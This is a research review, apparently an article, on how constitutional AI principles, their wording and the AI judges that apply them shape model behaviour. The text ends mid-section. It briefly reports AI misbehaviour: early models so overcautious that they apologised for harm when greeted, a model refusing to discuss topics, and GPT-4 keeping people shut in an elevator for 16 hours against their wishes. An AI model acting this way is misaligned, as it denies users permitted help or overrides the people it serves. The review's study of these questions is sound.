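Decisions outside the constitution could matter more than its text. In the first training runs for both constitutions, the models were so overcautious about harm that one of them answered "hey" by apologising for its earlier "inappropriate and harmful" responses. The researchers fixed this by giving the harmlessness data less weight. No voter had approved this setting, but it clearly changed the models' behaviour.

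Huang and colleagues also chose to merge similar statements, trying to include each of the public's ideas only once. In Anthropic's constitution, the word "harmless" appears six times. Training draws principles at random, so repeating an idea gives it more influence. This repetition might explain the Standard model's small lead on harmlessness, although nobody has tested it.

The benchmarks may also have missed differences that voters would care about. Two of the researchers wrote prompts to bring out contrasts between the constitutions, and the models answered some of them differently. Asked whether the moon landing was faked, the Public model gave evidence that it was real, while the Standard model declined to answer. Asked about legalising murder, the Public model tended to argue against it, while the Standard model tended to refuse to discuss it. When a user complained about a shopper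 with too many items in the quick checkout line, the Public model suggested giving people the benefit of the doubt, while the Standard model said that judging the shopper would not be constructive. These examples fit the public's preference for evidence and for encouraging good behaviour, but prompts written to find contrasts can't show how often the models differ in ordinary use.

Finally, both this experiment and the one by Bell and colleagues report one finished model per constitution. Huang and colleagues argue that any difference between their models must come from the constitutions, because they used the same data and random seed for both. That is a strong control, but it doesn't remove all the randomness in training. Once a few labels differ, two runs can diverge for reasons that have little to do with what the principles mean. Training several models on each constitution with different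 seeds would show how much models with the same constitution vary, and whether a gap of 22 Elo points is larger than that. Both teams also used fairly small models, which may respond to a constitution differently from the largest ones.

Collective Constitutional AI has a more basic limitation as a test of approval, because the researchers never asked the public to compare the two constitutions. Voters approved statements one at a time, and Bell and colleagues found that such ratings can fail to predict which whole constitution people prefer. The public constitution probably had more public support, given how the researchers chose its principles, but nobody knows how much more. The difference could be small, since about half of its concepts also appeared in Anthropic's version.

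### What later studies add

No other study appears to have measured both how much people like competing constitutions and how models trained on them behave. Several come close.

Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Alignment*, asked the public to approve only the goals for an AI system's conversations about mental health, and had experts write the rules for reaching them. They argue that when people approve a rule, they mix up what they want to happen with what they predict the rule will do. Public support for the sets of goals was between 96% and 98%, compared with 76% in an earlier project with a similar process, where the public voted on a policy for the model's behaviour.

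The experts were less certain about the rules. For each rule and goal, Konya and colleagues subtracted the share of experts who thought the rule would hurt from the share who thought it would help. The average was 0.35, on a scale from −1 to 1. An AI judge scored 65 responses using these rules, and its scores correlated strongly (0.84) with those of experts who judged the responses against the goals. This links public approval to an AI judge's scores, but the researchers didn't train a model on those scores.

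Other researchers compare constitutions by putting them in a model's instructions, which takes far less compute than training. In *MedConstBench*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave ten open models three sets of medical ethics principles and scored their advice on clinical dilemmas from 0 to 2. Principles based on World Health Organization (WHO) guidance worked best for eight of the ten models. But they lowered Llama-3-8B's score from 1.57 to 1.25, while principles from the American Medical Association raised it to 1.67. On a second set of questions, the WHO principles did not lower Llama-3-8B's score. Approval of the WHO text would therefore have predicted its effect correctly for most of the models, but very poorly for Llama-3-8B on the first set of questions.

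Length can distort such comparisons too. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) compares 339 constitutions for robots, also given as instructions. The one that best matched human judgements, at 84.3%, was among the longest, with 128 lines and about 300,000 characters. Few people would read all of it before approving it.

There are now better ways to check whether a model follows its constitution, which Huang and colleagues couldn't do directly. According to Semafor's *Anthropic’s AI ‘constitution’ shows early promise in regulating models’ behavior, researchers say* (2026), researchers split Claude's current constitution into 205 rules and found that newer models trained on it broke far fewer of them than older models did. Newer models differ from older ones in many other ways, so this doesn't isolate the effect of the constitution. *Democratic Preference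 Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) turns the public's 75 principles into a test, with 40 questions for each principle and an AI judge that ranks models' answers. The study uses this test to compare models trained on human ratings. Giving the same 3,000 questions to the Public and Standard models would show whether training on the public's principles made the Public model better at following them.

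## How much does the wording of a single principle matter?

Two constitutions usually differ in dozens of ways, so comparing the models trained on them can't isolate the effect of any one sentence. Kyrychenko and colleagues came closer to doing that in C3AI by studying principles one at a time, first through an AI judge's choices and then through a trained model's responses. Positively framed principles, which describe what a response should contain, did better in the judge's choices. But in the trained model's responses, most of the best results came from negatively framed principles, which describe what a response should avoid.

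### Matching people's choices

The conversations in the first part came from five datasets of human comparisons. The judge, Llama-3-8B, applied each of the 185 principles to each of the 1,800 conversations, producing 333,000 verdicts. Each prompt contained three worked examples, the conversation, the principle and the two responses in random order, and the judge output A or B.

Two of the researchers labelled each principle as positive or negative, and as describing a trait ("most reliable") or a behaviour ("avoids giving advice"). They estimated the effect of each label with a regression that allows for some principles and some conversations being easier than others. Positive framing had an odds ratio of 1.27, meaning that it multiplied the odds of matching people's choice by 1.27. If a negative principle would match 55% of the time, a positive one would match about 61% of the time:

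0.55 / 0.45 × 1.27 = 1.55

1.55 / (1 + 1.55) = 0.61

The paper describes this as 27% more likely to match, but that confuses odds with probability. Going from 55% to 61% makes a match about 11% more likely. Trait framing had an odds ratio of 0.95, which would lower a 55% probability to about 54%.

Kyrychenko and colleagues compared positive principles with negative principles about other things, so their result doesn't show whether rewriting a negative principle in positive form would help. Their illustration of framing, which contrasts "most reliable" with "least unreliable", makes it sound as if they wrote each principle both ways, but neither sentence is among the 185 principles.

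Positively framed principles could have an advantage simply because they apply more often. The three principles with the lowest judging agreement, all at about 51%, were against building a relationship with the user, giving medical advice and giving financial advice. One of the datasets consists of questions from Reddit forums on subjects such as baking and physics, and a rule against financial advice gives the judge no reason to prefer one reply about baking to another. "Choose the response that is more helpful" applies to nearly any conversation, and judgments based on it matched people's choices 66.8% of the time when the aim was helpfulness.

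### Did popular statements work better?

C3AI used the 20 statements that voters in Collective Constitutional AI had most agreed with and the 20 they had most disagreed with, though it didn't measure approval itself. It sorted the principles into six groups, putting two principles together if the judge tended to be right and wrong about the same conversations when following them. Both sets of public statements ended up in the same group.

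Taken at face value, this would mean that popular and unpopular statements lead the judge to similar choices. The group even includes two opposing statements, one putting individual liberty above collective welfare and the other putting the common good above individual rights.

However, the groups are hard to trust because they follow the sources of the principles almost exactly. A principle from Anthropic's constitution asks for the response that "presents less of an overall threat to humanity", and one from another list asks for the response that "indicates less of an overall threat to humanity". The two fall into different groups, each with principles from its own list. Either the judge is extraordinarily sensitive to one verb, or how the researchers processed each list affected the grouping. A better test would be to compare the average judging agreement of the 20 popular and 20 unpopular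 statements, which the study's data would allow.

### Grading the trained model

For the second part, Kyrychenko and colleagues took a version of Llama-3-8B that already worked as an assistant and trained it on 11,230 conversations about potentially harmful subjects, drawing principles at random from Anthropic's 58. The trained model and the original each answered 300 new prompts. The researchers then gave a separate copy of Llama-3-8B one principle at a time and had it choose between the two answers.

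| What the principle asks for | Framing | Trained model's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| The response that is "least threatening or aggressive" | Negative | 0.627 |
| The fewest unsupported assumptions about the user | Negative | 0.603 |
| The response most suitable for children | Positive | 0.550 |
| The least racist, sexist or otherwise discriminatory response | Negative | 0.347 |
| A friendly and socially acceptable answer | Positive | 0.257 |
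| Putting the good of humanity above the assistant's own interests | Positive | 0.247 |
| Ethical awareness without sounding condescending | Negative | 0.233 |

In Kyrychenko and colleagues' paper, eight of the ten principles with the highest win rates are negative, and eight of the ten with the lowest are positive. The researchers suggest that specific, action-based rules are easier for models to follow than abstract ideals, because models can't adjust for context as people do.

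Negative wording may raise a principle's win rate, but the evidence is thin. Four of the eight negative principles at the top are variations on avoiding offence to people from non-western or less industrialised cultures. The principle with the lowest win rate is also labelled negative, although it begins by asking for something positive. The comparison also doesn't separate framing from content, since the negative principles near the top mostly ask for caution and the training conversations were mostly about harm.

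The trained model's average win rate against the original model was 0.455 across all 58 principles, meaning that a judge reading the principles used in training preferred the original slightly more often. Yet the trained model did better on safety benchmarks. Its score for resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, rose from 0.447 to 0.580. It also did better on a test of excessive caution.

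The judge may have generally favored the original model's answers and fallen back on that preference whenever a principle gave it little guidance. A judge can fairly easily tell which of two replies to an insult is less aggressive, but will struggle to tell which does more for "the good of humanity". This would produce low win rates for abstract principles even if training on them had done no harm. Llama-3-8B also provided the training labels and graded the answers, so any peculiarity in how it interprets a principle could affect both.

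The principle with the highest win rate, about threats and aggression, was also one of the 20 statements the public most agreed with. This is a single case, and many principles with low win rates sound just as agreeable.

### The same adjectives in a different order

Two of Anthropic's principles list the same three qualities in different orders. The trained model won 57.7% of comparisons when the judge was given "Choose the response that is most harmless, helpful, and honest", and 33.7% when it was given "Choose the response that is the most helpful, honest, and harmless". The judge compared the same answers both times, so the difference must come from how it responded to the instruction rather than from training.

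With 300 prompts, chance alone could produce a gap of a few percentage points. If the two sets of verdicts were independent, the standard error of the gap would be

√(0.577 × 0.423 / 300 + 0.337 × 0.663 / 300) ≈ 0.039

The gap is 0.240, about six standard errors. The verdicts aren't independent, because they concern the same 300 pairs of answers, but the gap is more than four standard errors from zero even with the least favourable overlap. At least 72 of the 300 verdicts must have changed. The result also held for a second model trained on a 15-principle subset, which won 58.0% of comparisons with "harmless" first and 32.0% with "helpful" first.

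The judge may give extra weight to whichever quality comes first. The training was mainly about harmlessness, so putting "harmless" first would then favour the trained model. Nobody has tested this explanation, but the order of criteria does affect other judges. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) had six open models score stories and summaries on several criteria at once. Changing the order significantly affected the scores in 58 of 60 tests, by as much as 0.80 points on a five-point scale.

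Even so, the gap in C3AI is surprisingly large. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 judges the same items under two differently worded instructions, and repeated each instruction unchanged to measure how often a judge disagreed with itself. When an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model had to choose between two responses, rewording changed 8.9% of its verdicts and repetition changed 1.9%. Reordering the adjectives in C3AI changed at least 24%. C3AI probably had more close calls, because it compared a model with its own starting point, while *JudgeSense* used only pairs where people had clearly preferred one response. An error in processing one of the two principles is also possible, and running both again would be an easy way to check.

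If the effect is real, approval could hardly have predicted it. Few readers would endorse one of these sentences and reject the other.

### Rewording the instruction and nothing else

C3AI contains this comparison only because Anthropic's list happened to include two versions of one principle. Several teams have since deliberately reworded instructions while keeping the responses the same.

*Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) comes closest to a proper test of framing. It gave six judges the same rules for customer support conversations in positive and negative form. Switching forms changed between 2.8% and 10.1% of verdicts with the rules in English and between 3.8% and 24.3% with the rules in Korean, depending on the judge. Some of this is noise, since GPT-5.4 nano, the judge with the highest Korean figure, was also the least consistent when it repeated a judgement. Claude Sonnet 5.5,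 one of the most consistent, changed 5.6% of its verdicts in English and 3.8% in Korean.

People's approval may depend on framing too. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest, but didn't measure, that "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users" could win different levels of support, although they regard the two as logically equivalent. If they are right, a developer who picks the more popular version also shifts the judge's decisions in some close cases, without knowing in which direction.

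The wording changes in *JudgeSense* were mostly small substitutions, such as asking whether a statement is "accurate" instead of "factually correct". To separate the effect of wording from noise, Bellibatlu and colleagues subtracted each judge's disagreement with itself. After that correction, rewording lowered agreement by an average of 4.5 percentage points when judges chose the better of two responses, the task most like the one in Constitutional AI, and by 18.1 points when they rated a summary's coherence from one to five. Almost three-fifths of the larger effect disappeared when the researchers reduced the five ratings to "high" and "low". A checklist that asks for fine-grained scores is therefore more sensitive to wording than one that asks yes-or-no questions.

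The effect of wording varied a great deal between judges. Gemma-4-31b's paired choices matched 99.6% of the time, whether or not the wording changed. Llama-4-Scout's matched 93.8% of the time when the wording stayed the same and 84.6% when it changed. Within one family of models, larger models weren't always more consistent.

In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) report a far bigger effect. They gave five models the original and four rewritten versions of each instruction, and measured agreement with kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Repeating the same instruction gave a kappa of 0.89. Across the rewritten versions, kappa averaged 0.40 in the main table, though the text gives 0.24. Ten human annotators using the same rewritten instructions had a kappa of 0.80.

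Some of these rewrites changed the role assigned to the judge or the format of the answer, as well as the wording of the principle. Human checkers rated how Similar the tasks in each pair of instructions were, and the average was only 76 out of 100. Many of the tasks also used five- or ten-point scales, so the *JudgeSense* figure is probably the better guide for a judge choosing between two responses. The comparison with people is still useful because it suggests that readers may not notice wording differences that affect a judge.

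### Changes that ought to matter

A judge should give the same verdict when a rule is only reworded, but a judge that ignored its instructions would also pass that test. A good judge also has to change its verdict when the rule itself changes. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) tested both. The judges read records of AI agents at work, together with a written safety policy, and decided whether the agent had behaved safely. A rewritten policy counted as equivalent only if three human reviewers all agreed that it preserved features such as the rule's scope, exceptions and burden of proof.

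The table shows how many verdicts each change altered. In all rows except the last, the figures are percentage points above the rate at which the judge's verdicts changed when it read the same policy again. A negative figure means verdicts changed less often than that.

| Change to the policy | Four smaller judges | GPT-5.6-sol, a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences restructured | 1.2 to 10.4 | 0.0 |
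| Synonyms, such as "is prohibited from" for "must not" | −0.6 to 5.8 | −1.5 |
| Exceptions moved to the front | 2.7 to 9.1 | −0.8 |
| "Must not" softened to "should avoid" | −2.5 to 6.1 | 1.2 |
| Strict policy replaced by a lenient one | 32.0% to 70.5% of all verdicts | 59.0% of all verdicts |

In Weng and colleagues' study, replacing a strict policy with a lenient one altered several times as many verdicts as any equivalent rewrite, and all but one of the changes went from "unsafe" to "safe", as they should. These figures don't support their conclusion that judges react to meaningful and meaningless changes with "comparable strength". The frontier model showed no extra changes under equivalent rewrites. This is the most encouraging result for anyone who hopes better judges will solve the problem, though it comes from one model and one policy.

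For all four smaller judges, changing the rule from absolute to advisory (the "should avoid" row) made less difference than moving the exceptions to the front, which doesn't change the rule's content. This would probably surprise a drafting committee, whose members might argue at length over whether a rule should be absolute or advisory. Adding irrelevant details such as version numbers and review notes also changed between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts, before adjusting for noise.

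Other evidence suggests that judges sometimes pay little attention to the criterion. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), researchers reversed the criteria for assessing medical conversations and kept the responses the same. Only 16.8% of verdicts reversed for responses by Gemma, and 32.2% for responses by LLaMA. Not every verdict should have reversed, because a response that gives no dose fails both a criterion asking for the correct dose and one asking for an incorrect dose. The researchers also used a small model to write the reversed criteria, although they checked some of the results by hand.

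Kyrychenko and colleagues found something similar when they tested their judge, Llama-3-8B, on 50 examples they had written, each with one response that clearly fitted a given principle better. The judge chose that response 90.0% of the time when given the right principle, and 77.1% of the time when given a principle written for a different example. They attribute the 77.1% mainly to overlap, since a principle about one kind of question often applies to others. The judge would also do this well with the wrong principle if it could usually pick the right response by general quality and only occasionally needed the principle.

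The difficulty is greatest when a principle favours an unpopular response. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) found that models followed a stated criterion less accurately when it favoured a response that most people had rejected. Someone who approves a principle because it would correct a common preference, such as one for flattery, may therefore get less correction than the wording suggests.

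### From changed verdicts to a changed model

A changed verdict doesn't always lead to a changed model. What matters is whether the changes favour a particular kind of response. Suppose a judge prefers warm responses to frank ones 80% of the time, and a new wording reverses 9% of its verdicts at random. It will now prefer the warm response about 75% of the time:

0.80 × 0.91 + 0.20 × 0.09 = 0.746

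In the standard formulation of the preference model, the target gap between the two scores falls from 1.39 to 1.08. Training still pushes the assistant towards warmth, but less strongly. Most readers who approved the principle would not notice the difference.

Reordering the adjectives in C3AI had a different kind of effect, because the verdicts moved mostly in one direction. If a developer used these verdicts as training labels, the version with "harmless" first would set an average gap of 0.31 in favour of the trained model's style of answer, and the version with "helpful" first would set a gap of 0.68 against it. Training on the two versions would push a model in opposite directions, although both list the same three qualities.

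Weng and colleagues also found a rewording that shifted verdicts in a consistent direction. When they described safe behaviour before unsafe behaviour, three of their four smaller judges became significantly more likely to answer "safe". The rewrite changed more than style, because it also changed which verdict the policy treated as the default, but a reader skimming both versions might well approve them equally.

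Developers can reduce some of these effects by averaging over several versions of an instruction. Subasic and colleagues found that this made verdicts considerably more stable. Xu and colleagues shuffled the order in which a rubric listed its possible scores. For the judges that benefited, averaging over three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement that ten did. But averaging can't remove a tendency that every version shares. Clearer drafting also has limits. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clarifying a rubric made judges agree more with one another but not with people.

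These experiments all measure verdicts. Nobody appears to have trained one model on "most harmless, helpful, and honest" and another on the reordered version to see how much of the difference remains after training.

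## Why do AI judges read the same agreeable principle differently?

A small change of wording can alter a judge's verdicts. Two judges can also reach different verdicts from the same wording, because each model has to interpret it for the conversation being judged. He and colleagues, who compare AI constitutions with statutes, measured how often judges disagree about principles that Anthropic wrote for Claude.

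They took 56 principles from Claude's 2023 constitution and rewrote each as a rule that a single response either follows or breaks, so that "Choose the response that most..." became "Your response must...". They drew 1,000 real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT, and asked five open models (two versions of Qwen, two of Gemma and one of Llama) to judge whether the reply in each conversation followed each rule.

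### Putting a number on disagreement

He and colleagues wanted to know how far reasonable interpreters of a rule would differ. They call an interpretation reasonable if it relies on the rule's text, has some legal or practical logic behind it and doesn't contradict itself. The five judges stand in for the set of such interpreters, and the measure of their disagreement is Shannon entropy, which is higher the harder it is to guess the verdict of a judge picked at random. If a share p of the judges answer yes,

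entropy = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

| Split among five judges | Calculation | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | No uncertainty | 0 |
| 4–1 | 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32 | 0.72 |
| 3–2 | 0.6 × 0.74 + 0.4 × 1.32 | 0.97 |

When one of five judges disagrees with the rest, the entropy is already about three-quarters of the highest value five judges can reach. Entropy also doesn't measure whether the judges are right, so it is zero when all five make the same mistake.

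### Rules that hardly anyone would oppose

On 20 of the 56 rules, the judges were unanimous in fewer than half of the conversations. This overstates how differently they read the rules, because five judges who shared one reading of a rule would still fail to be unanimous 41% of the time if each slipped at random in 10% of cases.

Occasional random errors can't explain how much the judges disagreed on the two most disputed rules. One requires a response to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", fair treatment and protection against discrimination, and the judges were not unanimous on it in 94% of conversations. The other requires a response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", and they were not unanimous in 86%. If five judges voted by tossing coins, they would also split 94% of the time, and the average entropy of their votes would be 0.83, close to the 0.81 for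 the equality rule.

When He and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-32B to apply the equality rule under 12 different methods of interpretation, its verdicts hardly varied. At least this judge was therefore applying a stable interpretation of the rule rather than answering at random, and the other judges must often have applied a different one.

Most conversations have nothing to do with equality, which may be why the judges disagree about this rule. Suppose a user asks for help with a spreadsheet and the reply corrects the formula. A judge that takes the rule literally would fail the reply because it doesn't recognise a right to anything, while a judge that considers the rule's purpose would pass it because it treats nobody unfairly. This can't be the whole explanation, since a rule to "discourage and oppose" torture has much the same form and divided the judges in only 24% of conversations. The lack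 of a visible sign to check for may also matter. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges agreed more when a criterion had an explicit, visible sign, such as whether a reply refused a request, which a desire for humanity's benefit does not have.

Rewording the principle with "must" probably made the problem worse. Under the original wording, the judge would compare two corrected formulas, find no difference in how well they recognise equality, and produce a label near 0.50, from which the model would learn almost nothing. The 94% figure is therefore better evidence about training in which a judge passes or fails single responses, as with a rubric, than about the original Constitutional AI.

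### A default reading that nobody chose

Lawyers have long argued over two ways of reading a statute. Textualists apply the ordinary meaning of the words without guessing at the aim behind them. Purposivists ask what the drafters wanted to achieve, and will depart from the wording to achieve it. He et al. wrote an instruction for each approach, which they call Narrow and Broad, and picked out the conversations where the two led an AI judge to opposite verdicts. They then checked which instruction's verdict matched the one the judge had given without any instruction.

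All five models leaned towards the broad reading on average, to varying degrees. Broad readings dominated on rules about existential risk and about life, liberty and personal security. But most of the models leaned the other way on a rule about being ethical and moral, and on one against offending non-western cultural traditions. A reader could not predict from the text of these rules which way a judge will lean.

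A broad reading does not always make a judge more lenient. A judge who reads broadly would excuse the spreadsheet reply under the equality rule, but under a rule against harm could count hurt feelings or a damaged reputation as well as injury. In a study by He and colleagues, GPT-4 operated an elevator under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. The First Law, which many people would approve on reading it, forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. In the story, a couple who seemed unaware of a lockdown over a deadly virus wanted to go to the lobby. GPT-4 kept the doors shut, reasoning that confinement would do them less harm than infection, and was still holding them 16 hours later.

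### Would better judges agree?

The five judges in this experiment were mid-sized open models, but stronger models also disagree. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) had three leading models of the time check 5,000 responses against the whole of OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. The responses answered prompts designed to set one value against another. Claude Sonnet 4 flagged 48.1% of them as problematic, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%. On average, a pair of judges agreed on about 72% of the responses. Given how often each judge flagged responses, they would have agreed on about 52% by chance, so kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.42.

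Which judge was stricter varied from case to case. When the assistant wrote a home-school science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, as the user had asked, the o3 judge passed it because it found nothing false in it. Claude failed it, reasoning that leaving out two well-established theories sacrifices factual accuracy. When another user asked how banks score loan applications, Claude accepted the reply as educational, while o3 failed it for lacking a disclaimer about financial advice. Zhang and colleagues checked such cases and concluded that most came from different interpretations of the document rather than from carelessness.

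Human graders disagree in the same way when a rule doesn't cover a case. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes three disputed grades on essays for the Thai bar exam. All the graders had noticed the same missing citation, but the grading regulation didn't cover that kind of answer. One human examiner graded strictly each time, two graded generously, and three AI judges gave grades in between. Both the strict and the generous grades were consistent with the regulation, so a more capable grader would have found nothing more in it to settle the disagreement.

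A stronger judge can even do worse when given the written policy. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol judged 120 recorded episodes of AI agents at work. Adding the policy to its instructions lowered its score against the reference labels from 0.737 to 0.580, because it became too strict. The same policy barely affected a weaker judge.

A judge's reading of a rule also depends on which other rules it is given. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) tested six newer judges on 57 rules simplified from the Model Spec, giving them each rule on its own and then the full set. Depending on the judge, verdicts differed significantly for between 65% and 79% of the rules, and almost all of the shifts were towards leniency with the full set. In one conversation, a parent asked whether melatonin was safe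 for a 10-year-old, and the assistant replied that it generally was and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that this broke a rule on regulated advice when given only that rule, but found no violations when given all 57.

### From a reading to a trained model

He and colleagues warn that disagreement makes the training signal noisy. For example, if a developer averages several judges' votes into one label, a 4–1 vote sets a target gap of 1.39 between two responses' scores. A 3–2 vote sets a gap of only 0.41, so the preference model learns much less from it.

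But developers usually train with a single judge. If that judge applies one reading consistently, its labels contain little noise, and the model learns that reading strongly. The danger is that people had a different reading in mind when they approved the principle.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) gives a formula that separates a weak signal from a wrong one, for training in which a grader passes or fails each response:

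J = 1 − share of good responses failed − share of bad responses passed

When J is positive, training moves the model towards good responses, more slowly the smaller J is. At zero the model learns nothing from the grades, and below zero it moves towards bad responses. Suppose the people who approved "AI should be respectful" wanted candour, so a good response is a candid one. A judge that takes respect to mean warmth might fail 70% of candid replies and pass 60% of flattering ones. J would be 1 − 0.70 − 0.60 = −0.30, so training would make the model more flattering. The same judge could have a high J on ordinary requests, where warmth and candour don't conflict, and an average over all requests would hide the negative J.

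Moderate random noise does less damage than this. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a preference model trained with half its labels replaced at random scored 0.757 on a standard benchmark, compared with 0.843 for clean labels. With all its labels random, it scored close to chance. Results from reinforcement learning are mixed. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) found that models trained with 10% noise in their rewards stayed close to those trained without any. But *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found measurable losses on maths problems once 20% to 30% of the reference answers were wrong.

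In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model with the same medical rubrics under five different judges. The untrained model scored 0.257 on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, and the trained models scored between 0.296 and 0.339. The best judge produced about twice the improvement of the worst. The models' strengths also depended on the judge. For example, training with DeepSeek-V3.1 led to better results on emergency referrals, and training with GPT-4o-mini to better results on expressing uncertainty.

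Interpretation doesn't explain all of the differences between judges. Some of the judges rewarded length, and a model trained with one of them reached a 4,000-character limit in 97% of its replies. However, *QUBRIC* (2026) reports that three judges of very different sizes produced comparable models from the same rubrics. *QUBRIC* designs questions and rubrics together, which may leave a judge less to interpret, but the paper doesn't test this explanation.

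### Telling the judges how to read

Courts limit disagreement partly through canons, accepted rules for interpreting texts. He and colleagues adapted 12 strategies from this tradition, including Narrow and Broad, and added them one at a time to the judges' instructions. They tested the strategies on the five most disputed rules, using 5,000 conversations.

| What the rule requires | Entropy with no strategy | Lowest with a strategy | Highest with a strategy |
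|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising universal equality | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Desiring only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Flexibility and a preference for human control | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Few unsupported assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Caution and conservative judgement | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

Most strategies helped, but none was best for every rule. Treating a list in a rule as complete, so that anything missing from it doesn't count, worked best for the rules on equality and human control but was the least helpful strategy for the rule on assumptions. Even with this strategy, the equality rule left as much entropy as if the judges had split 4–1 on three-quarters of the conversations and agreed on the rest.

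A developer may get AI judges to agree more often by telling them all to read a rule narrowly, or by telling them all to read it broadly. The two instructions will lead to different verdicts, and so to different training labels. Voters who approved the rule have not said which reading they prefer.

To avoid choosing a single judge, Liu and colleagues used two and ignored the responses on which they strongly disagreed. Averaging the scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1 produced a model that scored 0.307 on HealthBench. Dropping the most disputed 5% of responses raised this to 0.347, slightly above the result with the best single judge. The gain may be fragile, since on a smaller test set dropping 5% helped, but dropping 2% or 9% gave a worse model than dropping none. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the filter could discard cases where only one judge notices a safety problem.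 For a disputed principle, it would also remove the cases where the judges disagree about what the principle means.

### Rewriting the rule until the judges agree

He and colleagues also had a small model rewrite five rules, imitating the agencies that turn vague statutes into precise regulations. They trained it with a reward mostly for agreement between interpreters and partly for staying close to the original text. The interpreters were all one model, Qwen2.5-32B, applying the 12 strategies. Seven people then scored each revision from −1 (the meaning changed significantly) to 1 (the meaning mostly survived).

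| Original rule | Best revision | Entropy | Average meaning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Don't promote or condone them | 0.265 to 0.027 | 0.43 |
| Respect privacy, property and similar rights | Don't infringe them | 0.345 to 0.096 | 0.71 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Include nothing that violates it | 0.317 to 0.051 | 0.67 |
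| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 to 0.033 | 1.00 |
| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce these risks | 0.337 to 0.016 | 1.00 |

These large reductions held on 5,000 conversations that were not used in the rewriting. The last two rows matter most to anyone who relies on approval. Everyone who scored those revisions thought they mostly kept the original meaning, yet many of the verdicts must have changed for the disagreement to disappear.

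However, agreement within one model is a weak test. The equality rule was among the most stable of all 56 rules when Qwen2.5-32B applied it in different ways, but different models disagreed about it more than about any other rule. He and colleagues didn't try the revised rules on the panel of five, so those rules could have the same problem.

Low entropy can also mean that nearly every response passes a rule, which leaves a model almost nothing to learn from it. The first three revisions replace a duty to act with a ban. A reply about a spreadsheet can't condone torture, so every interpreter will pass it. The new version on torture is also weaker in substance, since a response could describe slavery without criticizing it and still pass. Someone who endorsed a rule to oppose slavery might not endorse the revised one.

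A simpler method, which prompted a model for revisions and kept those with the least disagreement, turned the rule on long-term risks into a requirement for "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme". Judges can easily agree on whether a reply contains a song. Six of the seven annotators judged that the revision had significantly changed the rule's meaning, but a process without human review could have accepted it.

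*Agreement Without Alignment* tested whether AI judges that agree more with each other also agree more with people. In one version of a rubric, an editor model rewrote the clauses that had most divided five judges. In another, for comparison, it rewrote the same number of other clauses. On news summaries, rewriting the disputed clauses raised chance-corrected agreement among the judges from 0.577 to 0.646, while rewriting the others made almost no difference. Neither version clearly changed the judges' agreement with human experts, which was, if anything, slightly higher when the other clauses were rewritten. The editor had seen where the judges disagreed but had no information about which reading the experts held.

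Liao and colleagues applied a similar method to a whole set of rules. They compared a judge's verdict on the full set with its verdicts on the separate rules. Of all the conversations tested, their two best revisions fixed a mismatch in about a fifth and introduced a new one in 4%. Both revisions added rules about which other rules take priority and when exceptions apply. If the public had approved the original list, the revised list would rank the rules in a way the public had never seen.

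### The case for leaving a principle open

Precise wording has its own drawbacks. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* cites the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, who argued that people who write rules for the future don't know what cases will arise and haven't settled what they would want in them. A broad standard such as "respect everyone's privacy" leaves room to decide when a case arises.

Making a principle more precise doesn't always help. One rejected revision in He and colleagues' study expanded the privacy rule into a paragraph that listed names, addresses, phone numbers and other identifiers, and required that a response not identify any individual or group, even indirectly. Taken literally, this would make every history lesson a violation, yet four of the seven annotators thought the revision mostly kept the original meaning. In Anthropic's early experience, too, a broad principle about being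 harmless and ethical worked better than long, specific ones.

Courts make the meaning of vague laws more definite over time, because they give reasons for their decisions, higher courts can overrule those decisions, and later courts have to take them into account. But an AI judge's decision in one conversation doesn't bind it in the next.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* therefore looks to decided cases as well as rules. *Agreement Without Alignment* recommends using judges' disagreements to find unclear clauses, and a small set of human labels to settle what those clauses mean. A developer could keep "AI should be respectful" as voters approved it and attach a few dozen exchanges in which warmth and candour conflict, each with the response people chose. Voters could read these examples before deciding whether they still approved of the principle.

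## How much of the effect comes from the model and the training method?

Even if voters, developers and the AI judge all read a principle the same way, two developers who train with it can end up with models that behave differently, because they start from different models, compare different responses or mix in different data. Several teams have kept the principle's wording the same and varied these other factors.

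### A principle that needed a large model

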